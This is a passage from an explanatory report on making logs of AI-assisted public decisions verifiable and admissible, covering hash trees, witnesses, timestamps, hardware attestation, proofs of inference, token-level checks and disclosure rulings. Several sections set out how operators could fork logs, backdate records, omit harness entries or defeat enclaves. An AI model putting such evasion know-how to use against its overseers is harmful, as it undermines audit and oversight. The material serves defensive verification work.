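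These trees became familiar through Certificate Transparency, a system for website certificates, the files that help a browser confirm it has reached the real site. A careless issuer might issue a criminal a certificate for a bank's site. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*).

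Suppose the council's log holds eight decision records and the scrapyard refusal is number 6. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

```
                       root
                 /              \
            (1-4)                (5-8)
           /     \              /     \
       (1-2)     (3-4)      (5-6)     (7-8)
       /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
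      1    2    3    4     5    6    7    8
```

The council signs the root and sends it to an outside body on 14 May. In February it gives the owner's lawyer record 6 and three hashes: those for record 5, for the pair 7-8 and for the group 1-4. The lawyer's expert then does the following:

1. Hash record 6.
2. Combine the result with the hash of record 5 to get (5-6).
3. Combine that with (7-8) to get (5-8).
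4. Combine (1-4) with that to get the root.

If the answer equals the root that the outside body holds, record 6 was in the log on 14 May in exactly this form. The expert has not seen the other seven records. (The standard adds one byte before hashing a record and a different byte before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

The proof grows slowly because each extra hash doubles the number of records it can cover. Sixteen hashes cover 65,536 records and 17 cover 131,072, so a log of 100,000 records needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. A million records would need 20 hashes.

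A similar calculation shows that the council has only added to the log. Suppose the outside body also kept the root from when the log had four records, which is the hash (1-4). The council supplies (5-8), and the expert combines the two. If the result is the current root, the first four records have not changed. If the council had altered record 3 in the meantime, it could not find a hash that combines with (1-4) to give the current root.

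The signed statement also gives the number of records, so anyone who holds the root for eight records will notice if the council later produces only six. This works only if someone outside the council has a copy of the root, because the council could replace a root that only it held.

### Receipts held by the other side

The person affected by a decision has the best reason to keep evidence of it. In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed, dated promise to add it to the tree within a set time. After that time, anyone who has the promise can demand the short proof that the certificate is in the tree. If the log can't supply the proof, the signed promise is evidence that the log misbehaved.

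With the refusal letter, the council could email the owner a similar signed receipt containing the decision record's number and hash. If the council later replaced the record, the new version would not match the signed hash. If it claimed to have lost the record, the receipt would prove that one had existed but wouldn't reveal its contents. The owner would also have to keep the receipt, which looks to most people like a meaningless string of characters at the bottom of an email.

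A receipt is of limited use if the record behind it is lost in a power cut. Many systems return an answer before writing the log entry, because writing to a disk is slow. If the power fails during that gap, which may last only five milliseconds, the officer has an answer with no log entry. Hashes and signatures cannot fix this, because the software never stored anything to hash or sign. A faster disk only makes the loss rarer. A system can guarantee that the record survives only by waiting for the storage device to confirm the write before returning the answer.

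Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what the waiting costs. RuntimeGuard-AI, the prototype, checks a request to an AI system against a fixed policy, records the result and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field for whether the record is safely stored. (Beshane rebuilt the system after the code released for an earlier version failed to reproduce its published speed.) The operator can choose from three write modes. The figures are for four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes on an Apple M4 Pro computer:

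| Mode | What happens before the receipt goes out | Requests a second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered | The operating system accepts the record into memory, and the receipt states that it is not yet safe | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Data sync | The storage device confirms that it has the record's contents | 240 | 16 ms |
| Full sync | The device confirms the contents and the file's other details, such as its modification time | 244 | 16 ms |

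Safe storage is more than 100 times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the rate stayed about the same and the median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds.

The slow mode is easily fast enough for the decisions discussed here, so a council would have trouble justifying the fast mode. At 240 decisions a second, the slow mode could record more than 20 million a day, and an officer who waits several seconds for a model's draft won't notice another 16 milliseconds.

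Beshane also groups records into signed Merkle trees, and building one for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. The stated limits matter more to a hostile reader than the speed. The holder of the signing key can leave out records that are not yet in a tree, keep two versions of the log, or restore the entire folder to an older valid state. The prototype doesn't verify the times, user names or model names that other software gives it. Its signatures don't prove that a particular model ran, because proving that requires special hardware or mathematical proofs. The safe modes assume that the data has been stored when the disk confirms a write.

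### Entries lost under load

Some logs lose entries when events arrive faster than the system can record them. A reviewer who finds a gap may be unable to tell whether the computer was overloaded or an administrator tampered with the log.

In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran seven stress tests on systems that log what programs do on Linux. Their own system is called Nitro.

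| System | Log data lost, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, which has no protection against tampering | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2% |

Adding tamper detection to an existing log can make it lose far more data, as the middle rows show for eAudit. Nitro avoids most of this loss by having each processor core protect its own entries, so that the cores don't all wait for one key, and by timing transfers to suit the load. It also performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary work.

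Nitro is designed to defend against intruders. It encrypts the tags it saves, for example, because an intruder who could read an old tag could delete the latest entries and replace the current tag with the old one. But the auditor and the machine share a secret, as in Schneier and Kelsey's method, so Nitro does not settle disputes between the auditor and the machine's owner.

A licensing office will have a much lighter load, but it could still lose entries if two programs write to the same file at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simultaneous writes silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. The software for reading the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them. Letting only one program write at a time, as RuntimeGuard-AI does, prevents losses from simultaneous writes. If each event is numbered before it joins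 the queue, any entry lost later leaves a visible gap in the numbering.

### Two histories for two audiences

A dishonest council could keep two logs. It could show the owner a log in which the officer read the noise appendix, and show its auditor, who can inspect the document store, a log in which nobody did. Each log would have a valid chain, valid signatures and its own signed root, so the owner and the auditor could detect the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues warn that showing different people different versions of a log can evade their checks, and their standard does not include a remedy.

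Witnesses provide that remedy. Each evening the council sends a witness its new signed root and a proof that the new log extends the previous one. The witness checks the proof and adds its own signature. If the council then asks it to sign the root of the second log, the witness refuses, because no proof can show that this log extends the one whose root it already signed. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source logging project, the signature means that the witness has seen this tree and nothing newer from the same log, and knows that the tree includes everything it signed before.

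The council could still show one log to one witness and the other to another. A reader should therefore require signatures from most of an agreed group of witnesses. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the minimum is four, at least three would have to. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, similarly has readers check for a quorum before they trust a proof that a record is in the log.

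Witnesses can collude, and they don't read the records, so they will sign the root of a log that contains false records. The public network of witnesses also looks immature. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 purpose-built devices with trusted custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists working test witnesses and a production witness still under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs.

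A council doesn't need that network. A root is 64 characters, so the council could email it every evening to the public audit office, the ombudsman and a local lawyers' association. When a dispute arises, someone has to compare the roots. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that people often run some of the checks, forget the rest and assume they have verified the log.

### Clocks and trusted timestamps

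The times in a log normally come from the computer's own clock, which can drift and which the computer's owner can set. The scrapyard officer noted a provisional view at 13:10 and then asked the model for draft reasons. If the two programs' clocks disagreed by ten minutes, the log might show the request first, and the scrapyard owner's lawyer would say that the model had led the officer. A shared hash chain shows which entry the software wrote first, whatever the clocks read, because each entry contains the hash of the previous one, which must already exist.

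To show that a record existed by a certain time, a council can send the record's hash to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns them, without ever seeing the record. An expert can later hash the council's record, compare the result with the hash in the timestamp and check the authority's signature. If both checks pass, the record must have existed by the stated time, provided that the authority's clock was right and nobody had stolen its key.

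The timestamp sets only the latest possible date for the record. The council might have written it a month earlier. To set an earliest date, the council can include in the record something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's root hash from a busy public log.

In a more serious trick, the council prepares two records on 14 May, one stating that the officer read the noise appendix and the other that nobody did, and gets a timestamp for each. In February it can produce whichever suits it, with a genuine timestamp, because the timestamping authority signs any hash it receives without comparing it with others. A witness that follows the whole log would accept only one continuous history. If both records were in that log, an inspector with access to the entries could find them.

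Outside timestamps can also expose the use of a stolen signing key. A thief who takes the key in June can sign a record and backdate it to May. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes ignoring the date inside the record and using the time a public log received it.

Longer intervals between roots give the council more time to change entries undetected. If it sends one root each evening, it can rewrite the afternoon's entries before sending the root, and nobody outside will know. A reviewer would then have to take the council's word that the officer's view came before the model's draft. The council could send an extra root as soon as the officer saves the provisional view, before the software releases the draft.

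### Blockchain anchors or witnesses

Some designs record their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and whose past entries are very hard to change. Agent Flight Recorder builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and writes its 32-byte root, linked to the previous one, to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten false histories that branched off the true log. Checking the chains and trees alone revealed none of them, because each false history was consistent with itself. Comparing the histories with the roots on the blockchain revealed all ten.

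They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, the operator would have less than two minutes to alter an event before the next root went out. Sending a root every ten events would shorten that to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23. These prices change constantly with exchange rates and network fees.

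The argument for a blockchain is that the two sides don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with signed summaries, public logs and time-stamping authorities, and conclude that only the blockchain has this advantage. They reached this conclusion by analysis and did not test the alternatives.

The advantage depends on the reader knowing which blockchain account belongs to the council. Otherwise the council could anchor two histories from two accounts and later name the more convenient one. The design has the operator publish its account details separately, so the reader needs a trustworthy copy of that notice. The operator can also delay sending a root, and someone must still store the records, because the blockchain holds only hashes.

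Witnesses seem the better choice when both sides already accept some institution. The parties to an arbitration have often chosen an arbitral institution, which could receive the arbitrator's roots by email. A clerk could tell the court when the email arrived, so no expert would have to explain a blockchain to the judge. Anchoring makes more sense when two companies in different countries let their AI agents deal with each other and share no such institution.

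### Events that never reach the log

All these methods protect entries after someone has written them. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that these methods can't show that a log is complete. If an agent sends an email without logging it, its log is the same as if it had never sent the email.

A hash chain can pass its check even when the log contains false records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on one harness, a program that runs an AI agent, passes its requests to tools and records what happens. They added a hash chain to the harness, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed its check on all 28 false records.

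They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected the message, asked for a single request, and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs were missing requests, though each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

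Checking a record against a separate ledger detects tampering better than reading the record carefully. When the researchers altered 115 records in one place each, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then compared records with a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. This exposed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions, which appeared only in the record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

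The researchers ran that ledger themselves. If the council ran both the log and the ledger, one administrator could edit both. The AI supplier is a more promising second record-keeper, because its stored copy of every exchange matched the ledger exactly in the same runs. The council would have to arrange for the supplier to keep those copies until the appeal period ended.

The same weakness affects the teaching example by Zhao and colleagues. For one email, the agent's log lists a permission, the authorisation server's log shows that a person approved it at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway's log shows that an attachment with the same hash was delivered at 10:02:15. Three programs wrote those records, but the firm's teams exported them all, so a hostile reader would want at least one record from outside the firm.

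Figuera proposes that each service an agent contacts sign a receipt for what it received and publish the receipt, encrypted, in a public log. In the scrapyard case, the tribunal's register could issue a receipt for the officer's search for the invented appeal decision, and the council could not forge it. Figuera lists three obstacles: an agent that contacts no service gets no receipt, a service might collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

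*HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, numbers the events on each channel it monitors, such as calls to the model or messages between agents, so a missing number reveals an omission on that channel. The numbering can't reveal a chatbot conversation on the officer's own phone, so the council can offer only the officer's statement that there wasn't one.

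## Statements and proofs that vouch for the record

Suppose the council in the scrapyard case sent its log's signed root to a witness on the evening of 14 May, and in February every entry still matches it. The officer relied on the model's summary for the 36-page noise appendix, and the summary in the log covers the appendix well. The owner's lawyer now suggests that the real summary barely mentioned the appendix, and that a clerk wrote a better one after work and logged it before the root went out. Checking the log against the root can't rule this out, because the entry would already have been false when the root was sent.

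The council needs evidence that a specific model produced a specific summary from a specific file. A person can sign a statement saying so, an auditor can test the council's controls, a chip can report what software it ran, or an expert can check the summary against the model's calculations.

### Signed statements

An officer who writes "I used AI as an aid and reviewed its output" takes almost no risk, since hardly any evidence could prove it false. A better statement commits the officer to facts that other people's records might contradict:

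> At 10:42 on 14 May I gave the licensing assistant the whole file and asked once for a two-page summary, which I saved unchanged as output 1. I used no other AI tool on this application. I did not read pages 96 to 131 and relied on output 1 for them.

The AI supplier's records might show five requests for a summary instead of one, or an email might contain a different version of output 1. The sentence about other tools is harder to check, but it covers AI use outside the council's logs, and a single recovered chat would disprove it. Whoever runs the software should state the model's version, because the officer probably knows only the product's name.

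The penalty for a false statement depends on where it appears. An officer who makes one in a council file might lose their job. In English court proceedings, someone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing it can go to prison for up to two years for contempt of court. Someone who knowingly makes a false declaration in an American federal court can go to prison for up to five years for perjury. These penalties deter lies much better than mistakes. The Quebec arbitrator, who says he trusted his tool, could have honestly sworn that his authorities were real.

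The officer can write a statement in a few minutes, but the reviewer has to trust the officer's honesty and, if the officer wrote it months later, their memory.

Software can also sign statements, but the reader has to know whose key it used. Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI never accepts a public key just because it came with the signature. Otherwise, a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false summary with the private key and supply the public key to verify it.

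A signed receipt from the AI supplier might help the council more than anything its own staff can sign. *AEX* (2026) describes a way to attest to the messages that pass through existing AI services, treating the model as a black box. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The objection is a good one when a customer suspects the supplier of substituting a cheaper model. But the scrapyard owner suspects the council, and a large supplier has little reason to help a council forge a summary. A receipt that the supplier signed at 10:42, with hashes of the file and the summary, would defeat the lawyer's theory at almost no cost, though the reviewer would still have only the supplier's word for which model ran.

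### Independent audits

An auditor's report usually covers a system and the controls around it, so its value depends on what the auditor tested. Suppose the council's software is meant to save every summary automatically and prevent anyone in the licensing team from editing one. To test the design of this control, the auditor reads the settings and tries to edit a saved summary. To test its operation, the auditor picks summaries from across the year and compares each with the supplier's copy.

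Accountants who report on service companies make the same distinction. Their "type 1" reports cover the design of controls on a single date, while "type 2" reports also cover how the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months. A type 1 report dated January would not be evidence that the control worked on 14 May.

Even a test of operation is weak evidence about one case. If the auditor compares 60 of the year's 5,000 summaries and finds no differences, nearly 5% of the year's summaries, or almost 250, could still have been altered (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The scrapyard summary had about a 1 in 83 chance of being in the sample. The report would suggest that routine falsification is unlikely, but the auditor could easily miss a single forgery. The owner's lawyer should ask the auditor to examine the disputed case.

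The report is weaker still if it excludes the council's suppliers, because then nobody has tested the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues note in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that AI audits currently rely on contracts and manual processes, that auditors have restricted access to models, and that conflicting incentives can produce audits that don't serve the public. The council normally chooses the auditor, pays the fees each year, and can hire someone else next time. A hostile reader would prefer an auditor appointed by a regulator. Failing that, the reader would want the contract to show whether the auditor chose the sample and could publish a bad result.

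### Remote attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. Remote attestation lets an outsider find out which program is running there:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, known as the *measurement*.
2. The outsider sends a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before.
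3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a secret key that cannot leave it. The result is the *quote*.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the nonce is the right one, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) writes the quote as Sign(Hash(code), nonce). The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old quote as a new one. The program can also add its own data to what the hardware signs, which for the council would be the hashes of the model, the file and the summary.

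Schnabl and colleagues built something close to this. In their scheme, an auditor loads an encrypted safety test into an enclave and a model's developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the signed result in a public log. A user can later send a prompt to the same model in an enclave and receive a quote that links the hashes of the model, prompt and reply to the test result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such evidence in court after an accident.

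Their prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens a second. An uncompressed version on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU) produced 202. A 1,000-token summary would take the prototype about nine minutes, before counting the time to read the file. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors *without* the enclave.)

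Newer AI chips have their own protected modes, and the overhead is now modest if the software is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on NVIDIA's B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30–40% with standard software. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that unprotected runs produced 17.7% more tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-parameter one. Neither study tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software a machine starts with, switched off.

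The reviewer has to trust both the hardware's maker and the program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves the identity of code, not that the code is benign. A program with a built-in instruction to play down noise complaints would still get a valid quote. To rule that out, an expert needs the source code and must be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash.

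Having to trust the chip's maker is a weakness. Researchers have repeatedly found ways round these protections, through physical tampering and through side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from a working chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports a cheap physical attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chip makers. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. The party under suspicion has physical access to a machine in the council's basement, but a dishonest council would need help from a large cloud company's staff to tamper with one in that company's data centre.

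A late reviewer also can't supply the nonce, which is supposed to come from the outsider. The owner's lawyer, for example, wasn't there on 14 May. If the council chose the nonce, it could have obtained the quote in January. As with log entries, the council could prove the date by using that morning's root from a public log as the nonce and getting an outside timestamp for the quote.

### Mathematical proofs of inference

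A proof of inference (running a trained model) relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a supplier says that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and computes A × (B × r) and C × r. The two results always match if C is right. If C is wrong, the chance that they match is less than one in two billion when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime just above two billion. For grids of 5,000 by 5,000, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes 75 million.

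Proofs of inference extend this kind of check to every step of the model's calculation. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights (its parameters). It then expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and hashes all the intermediate values. That hash determines the random tests, so the supplier can't adjust the values to pass them. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns that the equations hold without learning anything about the weights.

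These proofs have recently become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another system the same month. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, from 2024, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

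| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Proving time | 388 seconds for one inference | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
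| Proving against ordinary running | Not given | 72 to 94 times the GPU work | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

FlashProve and Sable used different baselines, so their overheads aren't directly comparable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a licensing decision.

What a system proves matters more than its speed. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but against a looser test. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random draws and the point where the model stopped. If a proof didn't cover the stopping point, someone could cut a summary off before an awkward last paragraph and still have a valid proof of the shorter text.

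Both systems also prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable for exact equations. Sable's integer version agreed with the ordinary Qwen2.5 model on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, so their summaries would soon diverge. The council would have had to use the integer version on 14 May, because it couldn't prove in February a summary that the ordinary model had written. The length of the scrapyard file is also a problem, since it comes to roughly 150,000 tokens and Sable's longest test was 16,384.

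Song avoids the integer version by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. A proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. At the default setting, a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose that limit to catch suppliers who save money on a large scale, and says the guarantee doesn't cover small changes to the output. This is a serious gap for the scrapyard owner, because changing "frequent" to "occasional" might alter what the officer reads in the summary about noise at night.

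### Statistical checks

Methods that need less computation compare the record with a fresh run and check whether the differences look like rounding. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the supplier save a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes. A checker with the same model runs the recorded text through it and compares fingerprints. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The fingerprints took less than a thousandth of the storage needed for the full values.

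In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold missed slight changes, such as some forms of compression. They also identified a more basic limit, which is that the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. The clerk in the lawyer's theory could type a summary, run it through the model and record a perfect fingerprint. If the council made the fingerprints, they therefore don't rebut the lawyer's theory.

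Token-DiFR checks the generated text itself. The software chooses each token by adding random noise to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so a checker with the same model, input and seed can work out which token should have won. Suppose the model scores "frequent" at 9.0 and "occasional" at 7.5, and the noise adds 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. "Frequent" wins by 9.2 to 7.9. If the recorded summary has "occasional" instead, rounding is an unlikely explanation, because it normally changes the winner only in near-ties and the gap here is 1.3.

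More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps and could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than a two-page summary contains. When they pooled honest runs from different types of chip, the average sometimes missed the smallest changes.

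An expert checking the scrapyard summary should look at the largest gaps rather than the average, because one altered sentence would barely move the average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens. For one model, the average missed the mildest version of the fault, but a measure that gave more weight to rare large gaps caught it. An edited sentence should stand out because the checker predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so one edit doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest of the summary.

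This requires nothing extra from the supplier, and the checker needs only one pass through the text, which is faster than generating it. But the checker must have the model, the file and the seed. If the council rented a closed model, only the supplier could run the check.

### The disputed summary

Applied to the scrapyard summary, the methods give these results at best:

| What the lawyer disputes | Officer's statement | Audit | Hardware attestation | Proof of inference | Token-DiFR |
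|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model ran | The officer may know only the product's name | Shows which version the council normally used | Yes, by hash | Yes, by commitment | Very likely |
| It received this file | The officer's word | Only if the auditor tested this case | Yes, if the hashes match | Yes, for inputs short enough to prove | Very likely |
| It produced this summary | The officer's word | Only if the auditor tested this case | Yes | Yes, if the proof covers every token | Very likely |
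| It did so on 14 May | The officer's word | Only through the log | With an outside nonce and timestamp | With an outside timestamp | With an outside timestamp |
| The summary was accurate | The officer's opinion | At most a general error rate | No | No | No |
| The officer read it | The officer's word | No | No | No | No |

A summary is accurate if it matches the file. If the model misread a table of decibel levels, the chip would still sign the misreading and the proof's equations would still hold. The scrapyard model overlooked the withdrawal letter at page 187, and a proof would show only that it did. That could still help the council by supporting the officer's account of catching the mistake.

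No test of the model can show whether the officer read the summary. Only the officer can say so directly, and the times at which the officer opened each document may or may not support the officer's account.

The technical methods also can't rule out that the council ran the model several times and kept the summary it liked, though the supplier's count of requests would show the extra runs.

### What an expert would have to explain

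A judge can't check a quote or a proof unaided, but can rely on an expert to do it. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's framework for remote attestation, separates the "verifier", who appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the result. In court, the expert would be the verifier and the judge the relying party. The expert's rules for accepting a quote are part of the evidence, so the other side should see them.

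For hardware attestation, the expert would have to explain whose key signed the quote, what the measured program does, who chose the nonce, who could physically reach the machine, and which weaknesses in that chip were known in May. A judge can follow this without knowing any cryptography. For example, asking who could reach the machine is much like asking who had the key to an evidence room.

Mathematical proofs are harder to explain but leave the experts less to argue about, because both sides can run the checking program and should get the same answer. FlashProve comes with two such programs, one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean guarantees that this program accepts only claims covered by the system's security theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two programs agreed on every test proof, but that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version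 and the running code all match. The expert's main job would be to explain the claim in plain words, including whether it covers one token or the whole summary, and to say who published the model's commitment and when.

Statistical checks give opposing experts much more to dispute, because someone has to decide which differences count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one software package out of their main pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B because its harmless-looking variation was about as large as the variation from a real change in precision. They explain the choice, which seems reasonable, but a cross-examiner would ask what happens to the result when that package is included.

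An inspector with power over the supplier can take the easier route of demanding its copy of the exchange. The judge in the scrapyard appeal may not need any of this if the noise appendix is in the file, because the lawyer can compare the summary with the appendix and show what was left out, no matter who wrote the summary.

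## Disclosure, secrecy, retention and use as evidence

Even if the council keeps a good record of the scrapyard refusal, the owner's lawyer has to get a copy and then persuade a judge to rely on it. By the time the lawyer asks for a copy, the council may have deleted part of the record or have grounds for withholding it.

### Who can obtain the record

In an ordinary lawsuit, each side must usually hand over relevant documents, even those that damage its own case, and this duty can extend to AI prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing oil companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that in November a judge upheld an order to disclose the prompts because they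 determined what she read and so were part of the basis for her opinion. The group had already told the other side that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

The ruling interprets a rule about expert witnesses, but its reasoning also fits officials. If software selects which pages an official reads, the instructions given to that software help explain the official's decision.

Inspectors can collect evidence without a lawsuit, but it often stays with the regulator. In Britain and the EU, someone affected by a decision can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which may include an AI-written summary of their case. Freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone ask a public body for information, is better suited to finding out how an office uses AI in general.

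A British tax case shows how slow disclosure can be. Thomas Elsbury runs a business that specialises in tax relief for research and development. Applicants and their advisers had shown him letters from the tax authority, HMRC, with American spellings, em dashes and statements that didn't match the facts. In December 2023 he asked HMRC how the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models and what rules it had on human oversight.

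HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so might harm tax collection. It gave the same answer after an internal review. While the Information Commissioner was investigating, HMRC decided that it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted the new position, reasoning that ambiguity deters fraudsters.

In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). It called HMRC's reversal "untenable" and the claimed risk of fraud unsubstantiated. It also found that HMRC's silence reinforced the belief that its officers were using AI, perhaps without permission.

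The tribunal required HMRC to state whether it held the information, then either supply it or give formal grounds for refusing. The tribunal also found that the letters indicated AI use, but the Commissioner had not attended the hearing to contest Elsbury's evidence, and an em dash is weak evidence that a letter was written with AI.

*HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* (Hussey, 2025) reports that HMRC's response showed that the team was part of its AI plans, but gave no details on limiting caseworkers' informal use of AI tools. A taxpayer who received a strange letter would most want to know about that informal use. HMRC can also still rely on the exemption for tax collection. In July 2026 the Commissioner let it use that exemption to withhold other information about these claims (ICO, *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)*, 2026).

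Elsbury waited more than 19 months for his ruling, so someone with three months to challenge a decision in court would do better to ask for their own file immediately.

### What the keeper can withhold

Rules that keep deliberations secret protect officials' discussions better than they protect facts. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in passing that factual summaries in government documents may be open to disclosure because they are not "deliberative". An AI summary of a noise survey seems to be this kind of factual summary.

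An American agency could cite *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974) to justify withholding a model's summary of evidence. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold its staff's summaries of a long public hearing on the pesticide DDT. The evidence was already public, but the court treated the staff's selection from it as part of the agency's deliberations. A challenger could answer that disclosing a model's selection would not reveal any official's thinking. That seems right unless an official had told the model what to look for.

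Legal privilege is less predictable. On 10 February 2026, two American courts reached opposite results on whether an opponent could see a litigant's conversations with an AI.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read reports that a defendant had prepared with Anthropic's Claude about his possible defence. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. His lawyers had not asked him to prepare the reports, though he later shared them with the lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents at his home. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply because no lawyer had written or requested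 the reports.

In the other case, Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. The Michigan court refused because the request was late and the material was barely relevant, if at all. It added that the work-product doctrine would protect the material anyway. A litigant without a lawyer can claim that protection, and loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. The court regarded ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", so using them was not such a disclosure.

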